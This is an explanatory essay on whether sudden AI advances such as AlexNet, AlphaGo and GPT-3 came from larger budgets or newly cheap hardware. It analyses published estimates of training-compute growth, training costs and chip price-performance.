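# Larger budgets or newly cheap resources: what explains sudden advances in AI

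## Two explanations for a sudden advance

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is mostly gradual, but occasionally one system does far better than anything before it. AlexNet in 2012, AlphaGo in 2016 and GPT-3 in 2020 are the usual examples. One possible explanation for such an advance is that the laboratory spent much more on computing power than its predecessors did. Another is that computing power had already become cheap, and the laboratory was the first to use it for this purpose, on a budget that many others also had.

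### Training runs and compute

All three systems rely on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts from random parameters. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with more examples, usually many millions of times. This whole process is called a training run. The final training run comes after the experiments and failed attempts, and produces the released model.

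Each step requires arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The total for a run is its training compute. *AI and Compute*, a 2018 analysis by OpenAI, the laboratory that later built GPT-3, found a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest runs and showed how to calculate it for AlexNet. AlexNet went through 1.2 million training images 90 times. Each image took 0.75 billion additions and as many multiplications, or 1.5 billion FLOP, and OpenAI multiplied by three because working out the corrections takes more arithmetic than producing the answer. The total was about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine doing 10^15 operations a second for one day, about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI also estimated the compute from the hardware, which was two chips running for five and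 a half days at an assumed third of their rated speed, and got 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

Compute limits how large a network a laboratory can train and how much data it can use. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) points to scaling laws, the empirical finding that performance improves with more parameters and more training data. But steady gains in capability take exponential increases in computing power.

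Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, an image classifier, at the University of Toronto. In 2012 it beat the other entries by a wide margin in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. The three researchers trained it in five to six days on two graphics cards (GPUs), which were designed for video games and do many simple calculations at once.

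In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. It learned first from about 160,000 recorded human games (Carey 2018, *Interpreting AI compute trends*, citing DeepMind's paper) and then from games against itself.

GPT-3, released in 2020, is a language model, a network that predicts how a text continues. It could translate or answer questions from a few examples in its input, with no further training. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, its training took about 10^23 FLOP. That is some 200,000 times AlexNet's total.

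### Splitting growth into money and price

Laboratories pay for compute, so one identity holds for every run:

training compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar

The last term is price-performance, the number of operations one dollar buys. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and growth from one run to another then splits into a spending part and a price part:

log(compute ratio) = log(spending ratio) + log(price-performance ratio)

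Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million when a dollar buys 10^17 operations, for a total of 10^23 FLOP. Some years later, the price of an operation has halved and another laboratory spends $10 million, which buys 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twenty times as much. In base-10 logarithms, the growth is 1.30. The tenfold budget contributes 1.00 of that and the halved price 0.30, so spending accounts for about 77% of the growth.

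Subtraction would give a different answer depending on which change came first. If the budget rises before the price falls, the lower price adds 10^24 FLOP, more than half of the increase. If the price falls first, it adds only 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the increase. The logarithmic shares are the same in either order.

Recent growth rates happen to be close to the invented ones. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, gives figures for both: training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips by a factor of 1.49. These multiply to 5.2, close to the institute's figure of 5 for the yearly growth in the training compute of leading language models. Spending's share is 76%. The series do not all start in the same year, so the close fit is partly luck.

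Epoch AI also uses the logarithmic rule for a different division, into faster chips, more chips and longer runs. This division cannot replace the split between money and price, because a faster chip may simply cost more.

Comparing what two laboratories spent also means little unless both figures were calculated the same way. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware behind GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost $800 million to buy, but that the final run used up only about $40 million of hardware value and energy, since the chips remained available for other work. Spreading the purchase price in this way is called amortisation. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high, on average, as amortised ones. Neither kind of estimate covers salaries or the surrounding experiments. Cottier and colleagues think those experiments bring total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times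 that of the final run.

The identity leaves out the quality of the methods. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) adds it as a third factor, software, and multiplies all three to get effective compute. A method has higher algorithmic efficiency if it needs less compute to reach a given level of performance. In one measurement that Astral Codex Ten quotes, a network from 2019 matched AlexNet's accuracy with about 44 times fewer operations.

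### Two explanations, and the cases between them

According to the budget explanation, a laboratory made the advance by spending far more than its predecessors, at prices that were also available to them. According to the cheap-resource explanation, a resource had become cheap and someone was the first to use it, on an ordinary budget.

Chip prices fall gradually, but cheaper hardware can still cause a sudden advance, because the price-performance a field gets depends on which chips it buys. If everyone stays with ordinary processors while graphics cards become better value each year, the gap widens between the computing power researchers get for a dollar and what they could get. The first group to switch gains several years of improvement at once. In the identity, its price-performance jumps while its spending stays the same.

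A commenter on the 2020 essay *Are we in an AI overhang?* credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with a similar view: nobody gives AI researchers supercomputers until AI has been shown to work, so the field has to wait until a graduate student can buy enough hardware for about $1,000. The commenter names AlexNet as the case that proved Moravec right.

At an improvement of 1.49 times a year, price-performance takes a little under six years to rise tenfold. A laboratory that spends ten times the ordinary budget can therefore do a given run about six years before groups on the ordinary budget can. A larger budget seems to explain an advance that arrives that early, while falling prices seem to explain one that arrives once the run has become an ordinary expense.

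Real cases are more complicated, partly because cheaper chips can lead to more spending. Suppose the directors in the toy example would have refused to spend $10 million on 10^24 FLOP but agreed once the same money bought twice that. The logarithmic split still attributes only 23% of the increase in compute to the lower price, even though the $10 million run would not have happened without it. The split therefore cannot settle what caused the decision. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that more efficient methods will probably raise spending on compute, even as a share of GDP. Extending that argument from algorithms to chip prices is a natural inference, but still an inference.

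Extra money also stops helping once a single run can't make use of more chips. Nobody sells a chip a hundred times as fast for a hundred times the price, so a laboratory buys a hundred chips and splits the run across them. This approach, called parallelism, works only as well as the chips can coordinate. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, names "traffic jams across many processors" as one of three limits on further growth, along with expense and the supply of chips. OpenAI's analysts judged that diminishing returns to parallelism limited the value of larger runs between 2014 and 2016. Better ways of dividing the work then raised the limit. When a laboratory uses such a technique to run ten times as many chips, its spending rises tenfold, but its predecessors may have lacked the technique rather than the money.

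A firm may also have the money but not believe that scaling up will work. The essay puts the compute for GPT-3 at $5 million, at a time when Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development. Another commenter thought Google's laboratories did not share OpenAI's conviction that simple methods become powerful when given enough compute. This is an outsider's reading of other people's motives, but it shows why willingness to spend, meaning how much an organisation chooses to put into one training run, differs from how much it could spend. If the commenter is right, a larger budget helps explain the advance, but not why only one laboratory chose to spend the money.

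### Two kinds of overhang

Both explanations allow for an overhang, a gap between what existing resources would allow and what anyone has built, which could close suddenly. The term is common in the debate over pausing AI development, but its meaning varies. The post *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that researchers use several incompatible definitions, and suggests that the best one is how much the largest training runs could quickly grow. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term for a situation in which enough hardware to run many copies of a powerful system already exists when someone writes the software. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* applies it to cases where new algorithms use existing machines far better than the old ones did.

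Past advances are easier to explain if we separate unused cheap resources from an unused ability to pay. A stock of cheap resources builds up when hardware becomes better value but nobody applies it to the problem. Almost anyone with the right idea can use this stock, and there may be little warning because no large purchase comes first. Its size depends on how far price-performance has risen since the field last changed its hardware, and chip makers add to it every year.

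An unused ability to pay exists when nobody has spent as much on one training run as the richest organisations could afford. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests measuring overhang in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. *Are we in an AI overhang?* describes it as plausible that a large technology firm would spend $1 billion on a successor to GPT-3. If GPT-3 cost $5 million, that is 200 times as much, or 2.3 orders of magnitude more compute at constant prices. Only a few organisations could close a gap that large, and only once, because a firm already spending at its limit has to wait for cheaper chips or richer backers.

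It would not necessarily close overnight, either. By the same author's estimate, GPT-3's chips came to about 1% of one quarter's data-centre sales at Nvidia, the main supplier, so a hundredfold increase by several companies at once could exhaust the supply. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that, with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake and returns uncertain, investors build one step and see what it earns before deciding on the next. AI Impacts describes two extremes, one in which money converts efficiently into useful compute and one in which spending far beyond past runs brings almost nothing, and places the truth somewhere between them.

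### Four checks

For any particular system, four questions help to decide between the explanations.

1. Did its predecessors spend much less? If they spent about the same, the budget explanation fails. If they spent much less, it survives, provided that they could have bought the same operations at the same price.

2. How long had the resource been affordable? One can work back from the compute of the run to the first year in which an ordinary budget would have covered it. A gap of several years points to an unused stock, and raises the further question of what held everyone up. If an ordinary budget could not have covered the run even when it happened, cheapness alone cannot explain it.

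3. Could a group of ordinary means have done it? The price of the final run is only part of the answer, since a university group also needs engineers, data, access to the chips and enough left over for failed attempts. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, points out that figures for the largest runs describe only the best-funded projects, and that the compute available to typical researchers may matter more for progress. The cheap-resource explanation depends on those typical researchers, so their budgets are the ones to check.

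4. Did the extra compute produce the gain? Both explanations assume that it did, and a new method or a better dataset could make both of them wrong. The Transformer, the network design on which GPT-3 rests, appeared in 2017 in a paper whose training compute OpenAI put at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. Carey gives 1,860 for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of the same year. The most direct test is to keep a system's method and data fixed, cut its compute, and see how much of the advance remains.

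## The growth of training compute from 2012 to 2018

Judging whether a laboratory outspent its predecessors requires knowing how much compute they used. The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. Their chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, plots fifteen systems by date and training compute. The compute axis is logarithmic, so compute that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line. The best-fitting line shows compute doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about elevenfold a year, which Amodei and Hernandez round to tenfold.

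From AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, training compute rose more than 300,000-fold. Moore's law, the observation that transistor density doubles about every two years, would have given a sevenfold rise. AlexNet used 0.0054 petaflop/s-days and AlphaGo Zero, by Carey's figure, used 1,860. Based on these two systems alone, compute doubled roughly 18.4 times in 61 months, or once every 3.3 months.

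Some writers quote OpenAI's original figures, a doubling time of 3.5 months and a twelvefold rise under Moore's law. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) copied them the day after OpenAI published them. OpenAI later changed its doubling time for Moore's law from 18 months to two years, and rounded its fitted value of 3.43 months to 3.4 instead of 3.5.

### Which systems, and how OpenAI counted

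Amodei and Hernandez picked well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and gave enough detail to estimate that compute. About half classify images, and the others translate text, recognise speech or play games. AlexNet is the only one of the three famous advances in the series. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol is not included, though two of its successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, are, and GPT-3 did not yet exist.

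DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games, hardly fits the selection rule. It came more than a year after AlexNet but used 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, 1/200 of AlexNet's compute. Including such a low point early in the series makes the fitted line steeper.

OpenAI had two ways of estimating compute. Where a paper described the network in enough detail, Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33% for GPUs. For AlexNet they could do both, and got 0.0054 petaflop/s-days from the operations and 0.0058 from the chip time. The inputs as printed actually give 0.0056 and 0.0057, so the small gap between the two results may be mostly rounding. The methods also agree fairly well for four other systems (all figures in petaflop/s-days):

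| System | Task | Counting operations | Chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | images | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| DeepSpeech2 | speech | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | designing image classifiers | 22 | 31 |

The largest disagreement is about 40%, which is negligible compared with a 300,000-fold rise. OpenAI aimed only for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

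Two of the later estimates are less certain. One is the 79 petaflop/s-days for Google's Neural Machine Translation system, which OpenAI extrapolated from the chip time for training on a much smaller dataset. The production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed 10 to 100 times the compute. Amodei and Hernandez used the geometric mean, about 32. The ends of the range would have given about 25 and 250 petaflop/s-days.

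Neural Architecture Search is hard to compare with most other systems on OpenAI's chart because its figure covers a whole search. Google's researchers trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design, and OpenAI counted the compute for all of them. Each network took about 0.0017 petaflop/s-days, a third of what AlexNet needed. For most other systems, the chart leaves out failed attempts and trial versions.

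### Four eras and one causal claim

Amodei and Hernandez attribute some of the growth to chips that do more operations for the price. But they think the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. They divide the history into four eras.

Before 2012, few machine learning researchers used GPUs, which made every result on the chart hard to achieve. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs, for a total of 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days, because few groups had the software and equipment to train on more. From 2014 to 2016, the large results used 10 to 100 GPUs, each several times faster than the earlier ones, and reached 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days.

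At that point data parallelism, the usual way of dividing the work, stopped scaling well. In this method, each chip processes different training examples, and the chips pool their corrections before the network changes. With more chips, each correction is based on more examples. Beyond some number, the extra examples barely improve the correction, so the extra chips add little.

In 2016 and 2017, several techniques raised the limit on how much training could run in parallel. Researchers learned to train with far larger batches of examples. They also used architecture search, which can train thousands of candidate networks at the same time. AlphaGo Zero used expert iteration, in which the program searches ahead for better moves than its network would suggest, and the network learns from them. The program can play its training games on many chips at once. Google's TPUs, chips designed for neural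 networks, and faster connections between chips also helped.

OpenAI's appendix has enough detail for a rough test of the causal claim. Compared with AlexNet, Neural Architecture Search used 400 times as many chips (800 instead of 2), each 2.7 times as fast, and ran them five times as long. By the logarithmic rule, more chips account for 70% of the growth in compute, longer training for 19% and faster chips for 11%. The search is an extreme case because its small networks are easy to spread across many chips. The split is more even for Xception, a single image classifier that Google trained on 60 GPUs for 30 days. Half of the growth in compute came from more chips, a quarter from faster chips and a quarter from longer training.

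Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips in leading runs has grown by a factor of 1.69 a year, training time by 1.53 and chip speed by 1.41. More chips are still the largest source of growth, but account for only about 40% of it. So the claim holds up, though more chips were never the only cause, and longer runs contributed more than OpenAI acknowledged.

The claim's implications for the budget explanation are harder to judge, because it combines a technical cause with a financial one, and Amodei and Hernandez don't try to separate the two. They do note that the largest runs of 2018 used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. Most neural network computing at the time went into running finished models for users, so large companies already owned, or could easily afford, many more chips than they trained on. A shortage of money can't have held those companies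 back.

### Cheap breakthroughs, and the years before 2012

OpenAI also listed important results that needed very little compute. Of these, the Transformer used the most, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. The 2014 translation paper that introduced attention, the technique central to the Transformer, used 0.018. Generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones, needed less than 0.006. Adam, a widely used rule for adjusting parameters during training, needed less than 0.0007, and Word2Vec, which turns words into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, less than 0.00045. The variational auto-encoder, another way of generating new data, needed less than 0.0000055, about a thousandth of AlexNet's total.

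Most of these are upper bounds, and Amodei and Hernandez left them out of the fit. They still give reason for caution. GPT-3 is a very large Transformer, so the growth in compute cannot explain all of its performance.

In 2019 OpenAI extended its analysis to older systems, starting with the perceptron, an early neural network that it dates to 1959. It also added TD-Gammon, which played backgammon, and LeNet-5, which read handwritten digits. Up to 2012, training compute doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. OpenAI found little trace in this trend of the "AI winters", the periods when funding for the field collapsed. The estimates are intended to be right only to an order of magnitude, since many old papers give few details about the computers used.

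OpenAI thinks the change of pace in 2012 was probably due both to limits on how much compute researchers could use and to how much they were willing to spend. If research budgets had stayed about the same and people had just bought each new generation of computer, one would expect compute to have grown at the speed of Moore's law. The faster growth after 2012 must therefore have had some cause besides the steady improvement of chips.

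### Larger samples

Fifteen hand-picked systems are a small sample for estimating a growth rate. Choosing systems that used a lot of compute doesn't necessarily bias the estimate, though. If every system in the sample used ten times the average compute for its year, the trend line would be higher, but the growth rate would be the same. The selection biases the growth rate only if it becomes more or less extreme over time.

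*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. Each had to learn from data, advance the state of the art and be notable, for example through more than 1,000 citations or historical importance. The dataset includes 31 systems from the period between AlexNet and AlphaZero, about twice as many as OpenAI used. The training compute of these 31 systems doubled every 3.7 months.

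This estimate is close to OpenAI's figure, so the fast growth does not result from OpenAI's choice of fifteen systems. But the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 6.2 months, and a system's date explains only about half of the variation in the logarithm of compute. The sample is also biased towards famous systems, as Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge, and it counts only final training runs.

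Sevilla and colleagues then separated out seven especially large systems, beginning with an early version of AlphaGo in 2015. The training compute of the other 24 doubled every 4.5 months, or grew a bit more than sixfold a year. They prefer the interpretation that a separate series of large-scale models began in late 2015, when big companies started to pay for much larger training runs. These models used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the rest, whose compute they think kept growing at its previous rate.

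If so, it would be good evidence for the budget explanation, at least for AlphaGo. But the division is partly a matter of judgment, because Sevilla and colleagues marked the large systems by eye and then found a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. They say other interpretations are possible. A single trend that slowed after 2017 would fit the same points.

Epoch AI has kept enlarging this dataset, which had passed 3,700 models by November 2026. In 2024, it re-estimated the growth rate using 333 notable systems released since 2010 whose compute it could estimate. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date, then refitted it to random resamples of the data to estimate the uncertainty. Compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. For frontier models, those among the ten largest when released, the factor was 5.3.

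Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew 4 to 5 times a year, and it checks this rate against two later models. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, growth of 4 times a year predicts that the largest training run would use 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, and growth of 5 times a year predicts 3 × 10^25. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, released that month, is 2 × 10^25. Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, also falls between the predictions for that month.

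Its latest estimate, from November 2026, is that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6.

| Estimate | Systems | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 selected | 2012–2017 | 11× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 31 notable | 2012–2017 | 9× | 3.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 24, without the largest | 2012–2017 | 6× | 4.5 months |
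| Epoch AI | all notable | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI | ten largest at release | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI | frontier language models | 2020–2026 | 5× | 5.2 months |

Over five years, training compute would rise about 160,000-fold if it grew 11-fold a year, but only about 3,000-fold if it grew 5-fold a year.

For its newer estimates, Epoch AI often has to work from partial information, as OpenAI did not, because companies now publish less about how they train their models. It labels each record by reliability. The best are accurate within a factor of three, the next group within ten, and the most speculative within thirty.

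### The two Go programs that bend the line

Epoch AI leaves two 2017 systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, out of its preferred fit for recent growth in frontier training compute. DeepMind used most of their compute to simulate games that produced training data, which Epoch AI considers atypical of modern machine learning. The two systems also used far more compute than any others at the time.

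An outlier's effect on a trend depends on where it falls in the series. AlphaGo Zero makes growth look faster in OpenAI's chart, which ends just after it, but slower in a series that begins around 2017, because there it raises the start of the line. Epoch AI finds that frontier compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year after 2018 without the two programs and 3.3 with them. For the whole period from 2010 to 2024, including them makes almost no difference (5.30 against 5.26), because they sit near the middle.

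Sevilla and colleagues found the same effect when they looked only at systems that set a new record for compute. Without the two Go programs, record compute since 2016 doubled every 7.5 months, about as fast as before. With them, it doubled more slowly, every 8.5 months according to the paper's table or about every year according to its text. Removing the two programs raises the number of records from seven to nine, because later, smaller systems then count as records.

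Training compute grew quickly even if AlphaGo Zero is excluded. Neural Machine Translation, released in September 2016, used 79 petaflop/s-days, about 14,600 times AlexNet's total. That is a doubling every 3.5 months over four years. If the translation system used anywhere from 25 to 250 petaflop/s-days, the doubling time would be between 3.1 and 3.9 months. This calculation is crude because it uses only two points, but it suggests that the largest runs were growing very quickly well before DeepMind's big Go programs.

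Leaving out the outliers is sensible for predicting the size of next year's language model, but riskier for explaining sudden advances, because the budget explanation predicts systems far above the trend.

Epoch AI has an explanation for the fast early growth, though it says it isn't confident in it. It suggests that machine learning was in a compute overhang between 2010 and 2018, meaning that experiments were small compared with the computing power available. Once developers saw that deep learning improved with scale, they could increase training compute quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP (116 petaflop/s-days), they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, and growth slowed.

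Language models may later have gone through something similar. Between June 2017 and May 2024, the training compute of notable language models grew by a factor of about 9.5 a year. Epoch AI suggests they started from a low level and were catching up with the largest systems in other fields. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed to a factor of about 5 a year around mid-2020, roughly when GPT-3 appeared.

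Part of the slowdown after 2018 was due to AlphaGo Zero's size. Alex Lyzhov, in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted about ten doublings in the compute used by the largest runs between 2015 and 2018, and less than one in the next three years. By his figures, GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* also describes slower growth after the 2010s.

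### AlexNet and the missing prices

OpenAI's 2018 series starts with AlexNet, so it cannot explain AlexNet. It doesn't show whether AlexNet's compute was unusual in 2012, or whether someone could have used that much in 2009. The older systems that OpenAI added in 2019 help a little, but the compute estimates for them are rough, and many of them did quite different tasks.

OpenAI's remark that GPUs were uncommon in machine learning before 2012 is a short version of the cheap-resource explanation, offered without data. Sevilla and colleagues disagree about the date. Researchers were writing about using GPUs for large machine learning models in 2005, and others used them in 2006 to train a convolutional network, the same type as AlexNet. By 2009 a Stanford group had trained a network with 100 million parameters on GPUs. Sevilla and colleagues consider the practice common by 2010, and they see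 no jump in compute when deep learning took over. If they are right, AlexNet's builders were not the first to use GPUs for machine learning. They could still have been the first to use them on a problem as large as ImageNet, but the compute series contains no data on that.

The series is also limited because it counts operations rather than dollars. Sevilla and colleagues write that larger budgets "presumably" made the biggest systems possible, and the rough cost estimates they collected support this caution. Training cost an estimated $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3, though GPT-3 used slightly more compute. On these estimates, an operation for GPT-3 cost about an eleventh as much. Some of that difference comes from cheaper hardware, and some may come from different people calculating the costs differently.

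Costs have also grown more slowly than compute. Cottier and colleagues find that the amortised cost of the largest runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, while compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* still attributes most of the growth in compute since 2010 to higher spending and less of it to better hardware.

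## How much of the growth was money and how much was cheaper hardware

Laboratories rarely publish what they paid for a training run. Researchers estimate the cost from the amount of compute or the number of chips, and the estimate depends heavily on the price they use. Published estimates for AlphaGo Zero range from $1.5 million to $35 million.

### Turning compute into dollars

One method spreads the purchase price of the chips over their working life. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) assumes that a laboratory replaces its chips after two years and that training reaches 35% of their rated speed. On the general price trend for GPUs, a dollar spent in 2017 bought a rated speed of about 10^10 operations a second. Two years are 63 million seconds, so

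10^10 × 0.35 × 63 million = 2.2 × 10^17 operations per dollar

Epoch AI estimated the cost of 124 systems by dividing each training run's compute by the amount of compute a dollar bought at the time, using a trend in which that amount doubles every 2.45 years. For 48 of the systems, it knew which Nvidia chip the laboratory had used, so it could also estimate the cost from that chip's own speed and price. These estimates were about twice as high on average as those based on the trend.

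Estimating costs from rental prices requires fewer assumptions. The cost is the number of chips times the hours used times the hourly price, which already includes electricity, maintenance and the rest of the machine, but also the provider's profit. In 2022 Google discounted the list price of its newest TPUs by 37% for a one-year commitment and 55% for a three-year commitment, and presumably still made money. List prices are therefore better treated as an upper limit on costs for a company that owns its chips.

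Cottier and colleagues went back to purchase prices, but they multiplied the chip's price by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, then by 1.23 to cover the network that connects the servers, and added electricity. To estimate how much of the hardware's value a training run uses up, they assumed that old chips lose value as fast as new ones improve, which leaves a chip worth 72% of its purchase price after a year.

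Estimates of the hourly cost of the V100, the Nvidia chip on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, vary widely by method. Epoch AI spread a price of about $9,000 over two years, which gives $0.52 an hour. Cottier and colleagues list the chip at $11,458, or about $24,000 with the server and network. By their formula, a new one costs roughly $0.88 an hour before electricity, and less as it ages. According to Li's analysis for the cloud company Lambda, *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, renting a V100 in 2020 cost at least $1.50 an hour.

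Cottier and colleagues could compare their methods with real spending in two cases. Meta kept a logbook while training OPT-175B, its attempt to reproduce GPT-3, and the recorded rate of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours comes to $1.98 million. Cottier and colleagues estimated $1.5 million from rental prices and only $0.7 million from purchase prices. For BLOOM, an open language model, the project's total budget and energy records suggest the final run cost about $1.2 million, which is between the rental and purchase estimates. The purchase method may therefore give somewhat low estimates. Cottier and colleagues think the true cost of a run could be 0.3 to 4 times their estimate for GPUs, and 0.2 to 5 times for TPUs, which Google does not sell.

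Electricity costs much less than hardware. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours, which at $0.13 per kilowatt-hour cost about $167,000, or about a fifth of the hardware cost. Across the frontier models that Cottier and colleagues examined, chips made up 44% of the cost of the final run, other server parts 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%.

Salaries are a much larger omission. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of that cost with their company shares included, and 19% to 33% without them. These numbers are rough because they depend on guesses about how much of their time the listed contributors spent on the model (for most models, a median of 20%). Staff made up a similar share of the cost for GPT-3, with 25 contributors, as for GPT-4, with 284. If that is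 typical, leaving out salaries makes every estimate too low but hardly changes the growth rate.

The cost of a final training run also leaves out experiments. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of GPT-3's whole development at $4 million, about double what their method gives for the final run alone. A March 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* used evidence from the stock market listings of two AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and concluded that final runs account for less than half of spending on research compute.

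### Spending's share of the growth

A few weeks after OpenAI published its compute trend, Carey made one of the first attempts to separate larger budgets from cheaper hardware. OpenAI's doubling time of 3.5 months meant that compute grew tenfold every 0.97 years. According to AI Impacts, operations per dollar had improved tenfold every 4 years over the previous quarter-century, but more recently only every 10 to 16 years, for which Carey used 12. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, and then asked how soon this would become unaffordable.

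Carey's formula has a small mistake: it subtracts from the number of years that a tenfold rise in compute takes, when it should subtract the growth rate of hardware improvement from that of compute. Compute grew by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year. Subtracting 0.25 for the faster rate of hardware improvement leaves 0.78, and subtracting 0.08 for the slower rate leaves 0.95. The cost of the largest run therefore rose tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years. This is slightly faster than Carey thought, but the correction is much smaller than the uncertainty about hardware prices.

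The same range can be applied to the 300,000-fold growth in compute between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, which are about five years apart. If operations per dollar improve tenfold every 12 years, an operation becomes 10^(5/12) = 2.6 times cheaper in that time. At tenfold every 4 years, it becomes 10^(5/4) = 18 times cheaper. Dividing 300,000 by these factors leaves spending growth of 17,000-fold to 115,000-fold. By the logarithmic rule, spending accounts for 77% to 92% of the growth in compute.

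Epoch AI reached a similar result with many more systems. Across 124 systems from 2009 to 2022, the cost of the final training run grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or about threefold, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.56. In a similar sample, compute grew by about 0.65 orders of magnitude a year and operations per dollar by 0.12, so higher spending accounts for roughly four-fifths of the growth in compute.

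Epoch AI calculated most of these costs from the price trend, though, so they are not independent evidence about prices. The 48 systems with known chips are a better test. Their costs grew by 0.44 orders of magnitude a year, the same rate as when they are priced by the general trend. Laboratories used chips that cost more per operation than the trend, but the gap stayed about the same size, so it affects the level of spending and not its growth.

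Cost grew more slowly among the largest systems. For 25 of them since late 2015, Epoch AI found that cost grew by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 1.6-fold, with an interval of 0.1 to 0.4 orders of magnitude. The growth rate is low mostly because the sample begins with DeepMind's Go programs, which flatten both the cost and compute trends. AlphaGo Zero's estimated cost was 3.7 orders of magnitude above the trend for its date, or about 5,000 times the cost of a typical notable system at the time. No other system cost more for about four years.

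Cottier and colleagues avoided some of this by taking models that were among the ten largest when they appeared. Across 41 such models, they found that cost had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on rental prices give 2.5-fold. If compute grew four- to fivefold a year, spending accounts for only 54% to 63% of the growth. That share is low partly because many of these models ran on TPUs, whose cost Cottier and colleagues could only infer from the cost of similar Nvidia chips. Without the TPU models, cost grew threefold a year, and spending's share rises to between 68% and 79%.

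### Faster chips and cheaper operations

Growth in compute can also be split into growth in the number of chips, the length of training runs and chip speed. Epoch AI's estimates of yearly growth since 2018 are less certain for the number of chips (a factor of 1.50 to 1.91, from the 10th to the 90th percentile) and training time (1.37 to 1.71) than for chip speed (1.36 to 1.48). The number of chips explains 48% of the growth among the five largest models, compared with 40% overall. Better utilisation may also have contributed, since it rose by a factor of 1.1 a year in the 22 models for which Epoch AI has data.

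At a given chip price, using more chips or running them longer costs more money. Faster chips are harder to classify, because Nvidia also charges more for them. Its K80 was rated at 8 trillion operations a second in 2014 and cost $5,000. The A100 was rated at 312 trillion in 2020 and cost $15,000. Speed per chip rose 39-fold, but operations per dollar rose only 13-fold. A laboratory that replaced each K80 with an A100 would have tripled its spending, yet dividing the growth into chip count, run length and chip speed would attribute the whole gain to better chips.

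Separating spending from cheaper hardware therefore requires combining the physical split with an estimate of operations per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that operations per dollar improve by a factor of 1.35 a year, with a range of 1.25 to 1.47. If compute grew 4.17-fold a year, cheaper operations account for about 21% of the growth and spending for 79%.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, measured the machines instead of the training runs. From public data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, they fitted trends to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when they opened. Speed grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips per machine and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, so each explains half of the growth. But the cost of the hardware rose 1.9-fold a year after inflation, so speed per dollar rose only 1.3-fold a year, which explains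 about 30% of the growth in speed.

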